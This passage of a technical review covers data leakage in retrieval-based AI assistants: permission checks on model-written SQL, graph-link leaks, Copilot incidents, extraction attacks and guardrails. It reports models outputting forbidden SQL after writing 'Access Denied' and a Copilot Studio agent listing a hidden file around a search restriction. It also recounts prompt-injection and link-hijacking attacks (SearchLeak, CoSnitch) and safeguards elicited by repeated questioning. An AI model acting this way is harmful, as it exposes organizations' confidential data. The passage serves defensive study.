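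Permissions can also be current but too broad. In the model that OpenFGA recommends, anyone who can view a folder can view every document in it. If a board secretary saves the memo in a folder open to all staff, all staff can read it, and both filters will correctly let it through. The memo may go unnoticed for years, but an assistant that searches by meaning will find it the first time someone asks about the restructuring. The section on Microsoft 365 Copilot and other workplace assistants covers this problem.

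Summaries raise a different problem. Suppose a board member asks the assistant for a one-page summary of the memo and the leave policy, and saves it. The summary is a new document with its own permissions, and a filter can't trace its contents back to the sources. A safe rule would be to allow only people who may read every source, which here means the board. But under that rule, a summary of the salary table and the memo would be open only to people who belong to both HR and the board, and there may be none.

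Caches can bypass the filter. To save time and money, many systems store an answer and reuse it when the question is repeated. If the system files answers under the question alone, an employee who asks which teams will close can get the answer stored when a board member asked the same thing. No search takes place, so no filter runs. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists such collisions, along with reused context and shared pools of memory, among the ways information crosses from one user's context to another's. The remedy is to file each answer under both the question and the user's permissions, and to discard it when those permissions change. Some caches also reuse an answer when a new question's embedding is similar to an old one's, so a crafted query that resembles a board member's question could retrieve the board member's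 answer.

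## What changes when the system writes a database query or follows links in a graph?

In a plain vector search, the wording of a question affects only how the chunks rank. Some systems let a language model turn the question into a search command. If a user asks for HR documents about pay from 2025, the model can write a metadata filter, such as department = HR and year = 2025, that checks the labels stored with each chunk. If the answer is in a database, the model can write a statement in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. *Beyond Document Retrieval* gives the example of a customer's number of open orders, which no document contains and the database has to compute. Other systems store the collection as a graph and follow links from the items that matched the question to other items.

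### Why the model's filter can't be the permission check

Suppose each row of the company's data has a label for its audience: everyone, HR or the board. The assistant's model has instructions to search only rows that the user may read. The employee asks, "What does HR have on salaries in the Support team?" The model may well write audience = HR, because the question mentions HR, and the salary table passes that filter. The employee could also claim to work in HR. Either way, the permission check depends on what the user types.

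A program outside the model should therefore add a second condition based on the login:

results = (rows matching the model's filter) ∩ (rows this user may read)

The result can contain only permitted rows, so a bad filter from the model can only return too few of them or the wrong ones. *Beyond Document Retrieval* states the general rule that a model's output must never expand the data a user is authorized to access.

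Programmers can still combine the model's filter with the permission condition incorrectly. Suppose the model writes "topic is pay or topic is leave", and the program appends "and audience is everyone". Databases evaluate "and" before "or", so the permission condition applies only to the rows about leave, and the database returns every row about pay. An honest question about pay and leave could cause this. Brackets around the model's filter fix it, but a rule inside the database is safer because it also covers queries whose programmer forgot the brackets. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated 1,000 queries with typical bugs in application code and found a leakage rate of 0.2%, compared with none when the PostgreSQL database filtered the rows itself. The 0.2% depends on how often the simulated bugs occurred, so it doesn't predict the rate in a real system.

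### Can a model judge whether its SQL is allowed?

Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, tested how well language models follow database permissions. They took two public collections of questions with matching SQL, Spider and BIRD, and gave every database four roles. One role could read everything, one some of the tables, one selected columns of every table, and one very little. A program compared the columns each question needed with the role's permissions and labelled the question permitted or forbidden. This produced about 19,600 test cases from Spider and 35,800 from BIRD.

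In the simplest design, one model received the question, the database's structure and the permissions, and either wrote SQL or refused. In the second design, one model wrote the SQL without receiving the permissions, and another, the verifier, checked the SQL against them. The table shows F1 scores, which here reflect both missed and unnecessary refusals. None of these models received worked examples in its prompt.

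| Model writing the SQL | Spider, alone | Spider, with verifier | BIRD, alone | BIRD, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.797 | 0.877 | 0.701 | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 0.832 | 0.883 | 0.757 | 0.851 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.633 | 0.839 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.599 | 0.874 | 0.552 | 0.816 |

The verifier was GPT-4o mini in every row, which is probably why the scores with a verifier are so similar. When Llama or Mistral was the verifier, the scores on Spider fell to between 0.66 and 0.69. But with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o mini scored higher on Spider without a verifier (0.832) than with one (0.775).

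An F1 score doesn't show which way a system errs, and for the salary table that matters a great deal. Klisura and colleagues also report false permits on BIRD for permission lists of different lengths, and from these it is possible to work out both error rates for GPT-4o mini:

| Average length of the permission list | Forbidden questions let through, alone | Forbidden questions let through, with verifier | Permitted questions refused, alone | Permitted questions refused, with verifier |
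|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 characters | 20% | 9% | 8% | 5% |
| 8,000 characters | 37% | 28% | 12% | 6% |
| 22,700 characters | 31% | 54% | 31% | 3% |

With the longest lists, the verifier approved more than half of the questions it should have stopped. The comparison with the model working alone isn't quite fair, because that model had worked examples in its prompt and the verifier did not. These percentages also involve some interpretation. The paper describes its precision and recall as measures of refusals, but in these two designs they match the reported false permits only if they measure permits and the false permits are a share of all questions.

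Klisura and colleagues also fine-tuned two models, training them further on examples of permitted and forbidden questions. After fine-tuning on Spider, Mistral scored 0.933 on new Spider cases, the best result in the study, but only 0.663 on BIRD. Its false permits on BIRD rose from 8% with short permission lists to 40% with long ones. A company that fine-tunes a model on its current databases might therefore have to fine-tune it again for new ones.

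Some of the Spider result may also come from a shortcut. Shu and Lin (2026), in *Governed Deduction*, built 4,461 pairs of cases from the same data, each with one permitted and one denied role. In their first version, the permitted role was always the first one, so a classifier could get every case right from the role's name alone. After they shuffled the names, their simple linear classifiers fell to chance (50%), while a program that applied the written permissions stayed at 100%. These classifiers are far weaker than a language model, so we can infer little about Mistral from their failure. But the role with full access has the same name throughout the original data, and a fine-tuned model could have learned that too.

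A refusal doesn't always stop the query. Klisura and colleagues found that smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then the forbidden SQL anyway. If the surrounding program runs any SQL it finds in the output, the refusal has no effect. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure, in which a model applies the permissions correctly in its reasoning but still writes a query that violates them.

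### What the database can enforce by itself

*Beyond Document Retrieval* divides the permission check into three scopes. Suppose the manager of the Support team asks what Maria earns. Entity scope covers whether this manager may look up Maria, data scope covers whether a manager may use the payroll database, and field scope covers whether the salary column needs masking. Software outside the model should make all three decisions. If the company employs two Marias, that software also has to check permission before the assistant asks which one the manager means, because the list of choices would reveal the other Maria to a manager who isn't allowed to look her up.

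The paper tests this design on 21 invented questions, with four roles and two data sources. The system with separate checks never broke the permissions, while a system that translated each question into a query and ran it broke them seven times. The system with checks also gave the right outcome for 95% of the questions, compared with 43% for the other system. The test is very small. A correctly programmed check should allow no violations, so the higher share of right outcomes is more informative than the absence of violations.

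Databases have had access controls for decades. With column permissions, the database rejects any query that uses the salary column if the employee's role can't read it. Some products return masked values instead. With row permissions, the database adds a condition to every query, so a manager who searches the whole table gets only the Support team's rows. These restrictions apply whatever SQL the model writes, but only if the assistant connects to the database under the user's own role. Many applications use one account with broad access for everybody, so the database applies that account's permissions to every user's query.

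These controls prevent the leak but don't produce a useful answer. Fei and colleagues give the example of a sales analyst who asks which departments have the highest average revenue per employee. The model writes correct SQL, but the query uses the employee table, which the analyst isn't allowed to read, so the database returns an error. Masking can be worse, because the query succeeds and the user may not realize the results are incomplete. The model therefore still needs the user's permissions, so that it can refuse early or find a permitted way to answer.

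*Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) describes a system that enforces permissions while the model writes the SQL. The model writes one word or part of a word at a time. Whenever the next item has to be a column name, the system removes the columns that the permissions rule out at that position, and the model chooses from the rest. If no columns are left, the system refuses. It produced no forbidden SQL with any of the three models tested. On the Spider data from *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, the generator with a verifier leaked in 0.48% to 28.76% of cases, depending on the model.

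Permitted SQL can still be wrong. With the largest model, the queries returned the right result for 48.2% of the answerable questions on one benchmark and 18.2% on another. The method also requires access to the model's internal scores for each possible next word, so Miyamoto and colleagues could use it only with open models.

### How two averages reveal one salary

Miyamoto and colleagues also allow a column to be "aggregate-only", so the employee could ask for a team's average salary but couldn't list anyone's pay. This seems a sensible compromise, since an average of many salaries reveals little about any one of them.

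Two averages can reveal much more. Suppose the Support team has five members, one of whom works in London. The employee asks for the team's average salary, which is 50,000, and then for the average of the members outside London, which is 48,000. The London member's salary is the difference between the two totals:

5 × 50,000 − 4 × 48,000 = 250,000 − 192,000 = 58,000

If A is the average for n people and B is the average without one of them, that person earns nA − (n − 1)B. With totals, a single subtraction is enough. Both queries are permitted, and neither returns an individual's row. A rule requiring at least four people in each group wouldn't prevent this. The employee may not have to plan it, because asking for the team's average before and after a colleague leaves also reveals that colleague's pay if nobody else's changes.

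Rounding helps protect individual salaries mainly in large groups. If the database rounds averages to the nearest 100, each average can be off by up to 50, so the calculated salary can be off by up to (5 + 4) × 50 = 450. The employee would still know that the London colleague earns between 57,550 and 58,450. For a department of 100 people, the possible error grows to (100 + 99) × 50 = 9,950.

To block such calculations exactly, the system would have to compare each new query with every earlier one, including other employees' queries, since two people can pool their answers. Adding random noise to the averages, as differential privacy does, avoids that comparison but makes every answer less accurate. The safeguards described above don't attempt either. Miyamoto and colleagues guarantee only that each query taken alone follows the permissions. Fei and colleagues leave such inference out of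 their benchmark, and note that someone who can't read salaries might still estimate them from hourly wages and hours worked.

The company could instead forbid any use of the salary column. That would prevent the subtraction, but employees would also lose harmless figures such as the average for the whole company. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* gives an example of this rule in which a user who may see names but not salaries asks for average salaries. The single model wrote the query anyway, and the verifier stopped it.

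### From a permitted document to a restricted neighbour

Some systems combine vector search with a knowledge graph. An indexing program finds the names of people, teams and products in each chunk, and links the chunk to each of these entities. At query time, vector search picks the starting chunks, and the system follows links to related ones. Suppose the leave policy and the restructuring memo both name the head of HR. When an employee asks only about parental leave, vector search finds the leave policy, which they are allowed to read. The system then follows one link from the policy to the head of HR and another from there to the memo. If the system checks permission only during the vector search, the memo ends up in the prompt.

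*post-graph-rag* (2026) presents a graph search engine. The paper describes the same leak and warns that the language model can't distinguish the leaked facts from the user's own. The engine therefore applies its access limits to the links as well as to the search.

*Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 1,000 invented company documents, 50,000 emails from the Enron archive, and sections of annual reports from 20 companies. Thornton divided each collection among several groups of users and gave each text a sensitivity level. Vector search with a permission filter never returned an unauthorized item. The table shows what happened when the system then followed up to two links without checking permissions again.

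| Collection | Queries that brought in unauthorized items | Unauthorized items per query | All items per query | Items left after a permission check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | 95.4% | 16.0 | 110 | 56 |
| Enron emails | 69.5% | 7.1 | 45 | 25 |
| Annual reports | 8.5% | 0.4 | 39 | 22 |

The first row covers 350 ordinary questions. Another 150 questions, written to mention names that several groups share, caused leaks about as often (94.7%) but retrieved slightly more unauthorized items (19.4 per query). An attacker therefore gains little from careful wording here. Every leak took two links, from a permitted chunk to a shared entity and then to a forbidden chunk. The shared entity could be a person or a supplier, but dates and sums of money also connected unrelated documents. A better embedding model raised the leak rate for ordinary questions from 95.4% to 99.4%, probably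 because it found starting chunks that mentioned more entities.

These rates reflect how densely the collections are linked and don't predict how often a real company would have a breach. Thornton assigned the Enron permissions by department and keyword, and the annual reports are public. He also counted what reached the prompt, which doesn't always reach the answer. In a smaller test with three language models, unauthorized entities appeared in the answers at a rate of up to 0.32.

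His remedy is to check permission for every item the system reaches through a link. This reduced leaks to zero in all three collections and added less than a millisecond per query. The zero is almost guaranteed, because the check removes items using the same labels that define a leak. The more useful finding is that about half of the linked material remains after the check, still more than the ten items that vector search supplies alone.

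That figure depends on how Thornton built the check. His program follows all the links first and removes forbidden items afterwards. Entities belong to no group, so the check removes them too, but only after the program has passed through them and collected the permitted chunks on the other side. A program that checked at each step and stopped at every entity would rarely reach those chunks. Thornton suggests labelling each entity with the groups whose documents mention it, letting users pass through entities labelled with their group, and checking the chunks those entities lead to. He leaves testing this to future work.

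The links themselves can also be secret. Liu, Zhang and Wang found in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that graph-based systems may leak less of the original text than ordinary ones but are much more vulnerable to the extraction of entities and their relationships. If an indexing program reads the memo and stores a link from "Support team" to "closes in March", that link is enough to answer the employee's question. The link therefore needs the same permissions as the memo, even though everyone in the company knows that the Support team exists.

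## What has gone wrong in deployed workplace assistants?

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches an organization's emails, calendars and files and answers questions from what it finds. It searches with the signed-in user's permissions, so an employee who can't open a restructuring memo shouldn't get any of its contents through Copilot. In the main problems that came to light in 2026, this permission check usually worked as designed, and the failures had other causes. Only two of the five cases below involved query manipulation, and none has a confirmed, identifiable instance of misuse.

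| Case | What set it off | Who could receive the content | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW1226324 (January–February) | An ordinary question | The user who had written the emails | A fault that customers reported from normal use |
| SearchLeak (June) | A crafted query inside a link | An outside attacker | A researchers' demonstration, with no known misuse |
| CoSnitch (August) | A crafted query inside a link | An outside attacker | A researchers' demonstration, with no known misuse |
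| Oversharing (reported in December) | An ordinary question | Any employee with overly broad permissions | Claims of real cases, without names or numbers |
| Restricted Content Discovery (November) | An ordinary question to an agent | A user who already had full access | A test with two documents |

### A confidential label that had no effect

A fault in Copilot Chat, which Microsoft tracked as CW1226324, concerned emails that a user may read but that the company wants to keep out of Copilot. A company might want this because Copilot could otherwise put a confidential sentence in a document meant for other people. Bertram (2026) explains in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* that a "Confidential" label isn't enough to keep an email out of Copilot. An administrator also needs a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that applies to Copilot and excludes items with that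 label. The user can still open the email in Outlook.

Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of the rule after Microsoft repaired it. The tester sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content.

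During the fault, Copilot Chat summarized labelled emails from the Drafts and Sent Items folders. In an advisory quoted by Office365ITPros, Microsoft attributes this to a "code issue". Inboxes were unaffected, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*.

If the company's HR director had emailed the board about the restructuring, labelled the message Confidential, and then asked Copilot to summarize her week, the summary could have included the team closures. But she would have learned nothing new, because she wrote the email. Microsoft made this point in a statement quoted in The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*: "This did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see."

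The DLP exclusion rule could fail while access control held because the two are separate checks. The rule works only if Copilot's code enforces the label before using an email, and for two folders it didn't. Access control can't make up for that because it allows the director to open her own email.

Microsoft also claims that its data protection policies "remained intact". That is harder to accept because one of those policies had no effect in two folders, though the administrators' settings may not have changed. TechInformed reports that the public copies of the incident record don't show when the defect began, how many organizations it affected or how many emails were involved.

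The fault lasted at least several weeks. Office365ITPros reports that customers first noticed it on 21 January, but The Stack says it is unclear whether this was the date of the first complaints or of a software update that broke the rule. Microsoft issued an alert on 3 February and began deploying a patch within three hours, but the rollout was still under way on 19 February. Microsoft later told ITPro that it had deployed a configuration update to customers globally (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*).

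Office365ITPros points out that Sent Items is an obvious place to test such a rule because every sent message normally ends up there. The company could run its own Project Bunny test in each folder and repeat it after updates. Bertram lists citations, file titles and files uploaded with a prompt among the things that can still leak even when the rule works.

### Links that searched as somebody else

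The data security firm Varonis discovered a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search that could let an attacker obtain a company's content, and described it in *SearchLeak* (2026). An attacker could put a request to Copilot inside a link. When an employee clicked the link, Copilot ran the request as though the employee had typed it, and weaknesses in the handling of the answer let the results reach the attacker. The Next Web notes that tools that filter suspicious links were unlikely to flag this one because it led to a genuine microsoft.com address.

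The attacker didn't need an account at the company because Copilot searched with the victim's permissions. These typically cover emails, meeting details and shared files. Access to emails alone could do serious damage, since many services email password-reset links and one-time login codes. If the victim sat on the board, the attacker could also access the restructuring memo.

This is query manipulation, but the attackers in earlier sections searched under their own logins, so pre-filtering limited them to documents they were allowed to read. Here, the filter checks the board member's login, finds it on the memo's access list and correctly lets the memo through. The failure was in the controls that should have stopped a link from issuing a request and an answer from sending data to an outside server.

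Microsoft patched the flaw on its own servers. On 4 June, eleven days before Varonis published the details, Microsoft issued a notice, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), telling customers they didn't need to do anything. Microsoft rated the flaw "Critical" but scored it 6.5 out of 10, or medium, on CVSS, a standard severity scale. The score reflects a severe loss of confidentiality but no ability to change data or interrupt the service. It would be 7.5 if the attack didn't require the victim to click.

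In the notice, Microsoft answered "No" to whether anyone had exploited the flaw. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, nevertheless describes the attack as "directly causing harm" through data theft. Its summary is marked "AI generated", and neither Microsoft nor Varonis reports a victim. But Microsoft's answer can't prove that there were none, especially since Varonis considers this kind of attack extremely difficult for security teams to detect. The evidence supports calling SearchLeak only a demonstrated vulnerability.

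Two months later, Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) described a similar flaw in Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Here too, clicking a link ran the attacker's request in the victim's session. Copilot Personal can search services its user has connected, such as Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar. In one test, the researchers had Copilot retrieve an email containing a password. They could then get the data out through Copilot's ordinary ability to open web pages.

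Connecting an account gives Copilot standing permission to read it, on the assumption that the user will start each search. With CoSnitch, a search could start without the user. A company would be exposed through employees who connect work accounts to a personal assistant, which the company's own Copilot settings may not cover.

Varonis also found that a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory when a user asked Copilot to summarize the page. The instructions would stay there, even after a password change, until the user deleted them. Because the instructions come from the page, this part of CoSnitch isn't query manipulation.

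The researchers found the flaw largely by questioning Copilot. They asked why a link couldn't run a request automatically, and kept asking about the reasons it gave until its explanations included the technical detail they needed. A refusal that explains the safeguards can therefore help an attacker, even if it contains nothing from a restricted document.

Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches about eight months later, on 18 August 2026. Varonis saw no evidence of exploitation during that time. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, the flaw had a severity score of 8.8, and Microsoft fixed it on its servers, so users had nothing to install. Varonis sells data security products and has a commercial interest in alarming readers, but Microsoft patched both flaws and gave each an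 official vulnerability number.

### Files that were open all along

Both link attacks needed someone to craft a query, but the most common problem may arise during ordinary work. In the *Fortune* article *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, John (2026) describes a comedy sketch in which an employee called Brenda asks Copilot to help write her goals for the next quarter. Copilot finds a restructuring file and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February.

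Brenda is fictional, but the same thing could happen at the company if the board secretary misfiled the memo, as in the earlier example. An employee wouldn't need to ask about the restructuring, since a question about next year's goals might be close enough in meaning to the memo to retrieve it.

This is called oversharing. Microsoft's position, as John reports it, is that Copilot surfaces only organizational data that the user already has permission to view. But the access list itself has failed if those permissions are far too broad, typically because of sites shared with the whole company, public links, and group memberships that nobody has reviewed for years.

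Oversharing was a problem before Copilot. Office365ITPros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025) reports that Delve, an earlier Microsoft app, caused an upheaval by showing people sensitive documents. As with Copilot, the cause was carelessly set permissions, usually for a whole site.

Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of Zenity, told John that AI agents make these old mistakes easier to exploit. Companies relied on the fact that a curious employee would usually give up before finding a badly protected file. An agent can keep searching without getting tired or frustrated. This explanation of why the risk has grown is convincing, and it applies equally to employees who aren't looking for secrets.

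It is much harder to establish how often this happens. Bargury claims that Zenity has seen "many cases" in which agents revealed material information to employees who shouldn't have had access. But the article gives no number and names no company, and Zenity sells software for policing agents. In Patient Safety Learning's *Copilot has arrived in the NHS*, a health service worker describes logging in for the first time and finding HR folders, meeting notes and files with sensitive patient information. The worker closed Copilot at once and alerted the information governance team. This single account is unverified and leaves unclear whether the worker's job entitled them to those files. Neither account gives a usable estimate of how common oversharing is, or shows that anyone used Copilot to look for secrets.

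### A hidden site that an agent could still list

Correcting the permissions fixes oversharing, but this can take a large organization a long time. As a stopgap, Microsoft offers Restricted Content Discovery, a setting that administrators switch on for individual SharePoint sites. According to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*, it keeps a site's files out of organization-wide search and Copilot while administrators check who should have access. The setting originally exempted files the user had recently worked with, but Microsoft later announced that it would remove this exemption.

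The setting leaves permissions unchanged, so if the company applied it to the folder with the misplaced memo, an employee with the address could still open the file. In 2025, Office365ITPros described the setting as hiding content from both Copilot and agents. Julian Kusenberg and Tomislav Karafilov tested that claim, and Heil (2026) reports their findings in *Restricted Content Discovery Hides Files. It Doesn't Stop Your Agents*.

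They switched on the setting for a site with two Word documents and searched for a distinctive keyword, using an account with full access to both files. SharePoint's organization-wide search, Copilot Chat and Copilot Search all found nothing. A search within the site found the file, as Microsoft states in its documentation.

Kusenberg and Karafilov then put the question to an agent made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom assistants. They had configured the site as one of its sources. The agent searched for the keyword, then by meaning, then with variations, without success. Finally, it used another tool to list the site's files by modification date, found the hidden file there, analysed it and returned a summary with citations.

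Nobody had told the agent to look for a way around the setting. It had several tools for reaching the same site, and hiding the file from search didn't hide it from the tool that lists files. As with CW1226324, a restriction separate from the access list applied to some ways of reaching the content but not all.

The user could already open the file, so the test didn't demonstrate a permission bypass. The site was also already among the agent's sources, so the agent didn't have to discover it. Heil suggests that an agent might reveal files from a hidden HR site to any employee if the site were open to the whole company, but he treats this as a hypothesis because the test didn't include a broad group of users. It is also unclear whether Microsoft intended this behaviour and whether an agent published for general use would do the same.

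Heil mentions no product fix. He advises companies to correct the permissions and, for sites that must stay closed in the meantime, to use Restricted Access Control, which limits who can open the site. Companies can also apply labels with encryption to individual documents. He also recommends asking an agent the same question from several accounts, including one without access to the files.

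## Which defences help when users may consult a collection but not copy it?

Every employee may search the licensed legal handbook, so a permission filter lets all 1,000 of its chunks through. A defence therefore has to limit how much of the text the assistant reveals or how closely its answers follow the original, while keeping the handbook useful to someone with a question about notice periods.

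### Six attacks against four defences

The broadest comparison so far is *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which runs six extraction attacks under common settings. The collections are medical dialogues, Enron emails, *Harry Potter* text and Pokémon descriptions. The tests use three embedding models and four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B).

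Three of the attacks each send one kind of random query, which may be random sentences, random word fragments, or text built to match the vector of a random Wikipedia sentence. The other three adapt to earlier answers. DGEA, the method by Cohen and colleagues, moves away from everything already extracted, CopyBreak is a later version of RAG-Thief, and IKEA asks ordinary questions. All except IKEA tell the model to repeat its context.

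The four defences act at different stages. Before the search, a language model can block queries that seem intended to extract text. During the search, the system can drop chunks below a minimum similarity score, even if they rank in the top k. When the system generates an answer, it can instruct the model to withhold raw or private text, or to summarize only what is needed to answer the question.

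The next table covers the similarity threshold. Each figure is the number of different chunks retrieved divided by the total retrieved, counting repeats, averaged over the four collections. The last two columns use an improved version of each attack, in which every new query must also differ from the earlier ones.

| Attack | No defence | Threshold | Improved attack, no defence | Improved attack, threshold |
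|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 11.7% | 6.0% | 12.4% | 7.7% |
| Random fragments | 20.3% | 11.2% | 25.1% | 14.3% |
| Random Wikipedia vectors | 56.9% | 28.7% | 71.8% | 36.8% |
| DGEA | 60.9% | 24.0% | 67.2% | 30.4% |
| CopyBreak | 26.5% | 22.4% | 27.7% | 23.4% |
| IKEA | 24.5% | 31.3% | 35.5% | 36.5% |

IKEA's figure rises under the threshold, but the attacker didn't necessarily get more. If the threshold removes mostly repeats, the total shrinks and the share of different chunks rises. DGEA's high score also depends on the attacker having the same embedding model as the retriever. With a different model, its score drops sharply, while IKEA and CopyBreak each do about as well with either model.

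The benchmark rates the threshold as the strongest defence, but its effectiveness depends on where the operator sets it. The best matches for DGEA's queries typically score around 0.2, and those for IKEA and CopyBreak around 0.4. A threshold of 0.3 therefore weakens DGEA but leaves the other two mostly unaffected. A threshold of 0.5 stops nearly everything, but recall for ordinary use falls greatly between 0.3 and 0.7. IKEA's questions resemble the ones employees ask, so a threshold that blocks them is likely to block ordinary questions too. The paper describes the effect on ordinary answers only in words, so an operator can't use its results to choose a good setting.

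Blocking suspicious queries stopped most of the attacks but not IKEA, whose questions contain nothing suspicious. The instruction against revealing text reduced leakage from most attacks, but not from IKEA. The tests didn't include SECRET, which had extracted almost as much with such an instruction as without it.

Summarizing comes closest to what the handbook's licence requires, because the employee learns the content without receiving the original wording. On a set of Vietnamese medical questions, it cut the word overlap between answers and retrieved chunks from 100% to 4% for random fragments and from 99% to 13% for DGEA. It reduced overlap less on Chinese dialogues, from 61% to 36% and from 53% to 21%, respectively. The searches returned about as many different chunks as before, so the reduction came entirely from how the model wrote its answers.

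IKEA's overlap was at most 2% on these two sets, even with no defence. But the formula, as written, uses one similarity score per IKEA answer and divides by the number of chunks, so with ten chunks per search the attack could never exceed 10%. Low overlap is still consistent with IKEA's method, which collects paraphrased facts.

The company could also rewrite the whole handbook once and index only the new version. SAGE, a method of this type, allowed less leakage than summarizing or the instruction, but the answers still had an average semantic similarity of 53% to the retrieved text. Rewriting is impractical for large collections, according to the benchmark, because rewriting the 517,000 Enron emails would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days. That objection doesn't apply to one book, since rewriting 1,000 chunks would cost about $1 to $12 at the per-item costs for the four collections.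 Accuracy is the harder problem, because a lawyer would have to check the new version and some legal questions depend on the exact wording.

### Guardrails that read the retrieved text

A guardrail could compare each answer with the retrieved chunks and block answers that copy too much. But it would have to read the chunks, and *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) found that extra text changes a guardrail's verdicts even when the text is harmless.

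The study tested three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, the latter set up as guardrails. Each guardrail judged 6,795 harmful queries, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages retrieved for the query. It also judged about 54,000 answers from eight language models, with and without the passages. A smaller test used 1,569 safe queries that sound dangerous.

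| What the guardrail judged | Verdicts that changed | Changes from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries | 10.9% (3–24% by guardrail) | 72% |
| Answers to harmful queries | 8.4% (5–15% by guardrail) | 64% of 150 checked by hand |
| Safe queries | About 14% | 33% |

The passages seem to push verdicts towards "safe", which corrects some false alarms on safe queries but also causes some harmful queries to be missed. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable on harmful queries. It changed 24% of its verdicts, and about nine in ten of those changes were for the worse. A single passage caused most of the effect. Randomly chosen passages also caused it, though the effect was usually smaller.

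Two simple remedies helped little. In the larger gpt-oss model, more reasoning reduced the changes by about 0.5 percentage points for queries and 1.5 for answers. Prompting the guardrail to ignore retrieved documents reduced the changes in several cases, but for four of the five guardrails, a larger share of the remaining changes on harmful queries went from right to wrong.

She and colleagues tested harmful content, so their figures don't show how often a guardrail would miss a copied paragraph. The company may not need a language model to detect literal copying. An ordinary program can look for long runs of words that an answer shares with a retrieved chunk, and it will give the same result every time. It would miss paraphrases, which this licence permits, and text that the attacker had persuaded the model to disguise.

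### Editing the text before the answering model gets the question

In Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *SD-RAG*, the control acts on the retrieved text itself. The owner writes privacy rules in plain language, such as "hide the names of patients", and can change them later without rebuilding the collection. The system then works in four steps:

1. At indexing time, it embeds each rule and attaches it to the chunks most similar to it. In one test with 639 chunks and 120 rules, each rule went to 50 chunks.
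2. When a query arrives, the retriever selects chunks as usual. The system gathers the rules attached to them, ranks those rules and keeps the best matches.
3. A language model edits the chunks according to the rules. It either replaces the sensitive words with placeholders or rephrases the passage. Its prompt contains the chunks and the rules but not the user's question.
4. A model receives the edited chunks together with the question and writes the answer.

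The order matters because of prompt injection, here a query that tells the model to disregard its rules. If the raw chunks, the rules and the question are all in one prompt, a successful injection can make the model print the raw chunks. In SD-RAG, the injection reaches only the answering model, which receives edited text instead of the raw chunks. Al Masoud and colleagues turn this into a design principle that a prompt must not combine unfiltered data with unfiltered user input if an untrusted user will receive the output.

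The tests used synthetic articles and two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The privacy score is the share of relevant rules that an answer satisfies. The completeness score compares the answer with the facts it could safely have included. The baseline puts the rules, text and question into one prompt.

| Method | Privacy, ordinary query | Privacy, injection | Completeness, ordinary query | Completeness, injection |
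|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| SD-RAG, rephrasing | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| SD-RAG, placeholders | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The "58% improvement" in the abstract is the 58-percentage-point difference between 0.20 and 0.78 under an injection attack. The placeholders worked well, but even without an attack the answers broke about one relevant rule in six. The editing model probably missed those details, and no later step would catch them.

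The measured loss of completeness is small but may understate the real loss. Under injection, the models mostly recited their context instead of answering the question, and this still scored 0.58. An ordinary answer that scores 0.60 is therefore rated only slightly higher than one that ignores the question. SD-RAG also needs at least two model calls, compared with one for the baseline. The placeholder version was the slowest, though Al Masoud and colleagues don't consider the delay dramatic.

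The user's question still influences the editing. It determines which chunks the retriever selects and, in the best of the five methods for ranking rules, affects which rules remain after step 2. A carefully worded query might push an important rule off the list. The results don't show whether this would work, because the injection in the tests was one simple handwritten template aimed at the answering model.

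For the handbook, the company could use the rephrasing version of SD-RAG with a rule that passages must keep their meaning but lose their exact wording. But SD-RAG was built to hide kinds of detail, and it doesn't count how much a user has already received or connect one answer with another. The SD-RAG paper describes a police database with a rule against naming people who committed minor offences. Someone who knows that the database contains only one John Doe asks what offence he committed, and the system replies that "a man" didn't pay for parking, which still identifies him even without his name.

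### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any one document can affect what the system outputs. Take two collections, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra document. A randomized system M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. The term δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If δ is zero, no output is more than e^ε times as likely with the document as without it, so a small ε (epsilon) gives a strong guarantee.

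The employer used this same likelihood ratio to test whether an applicant's referral letter was in the clinic's records. The table shows how much protection the promise gives if the employer starts with a 1% suspicion and δ is zero. The last column gives the highest AUC any membership test could reach.

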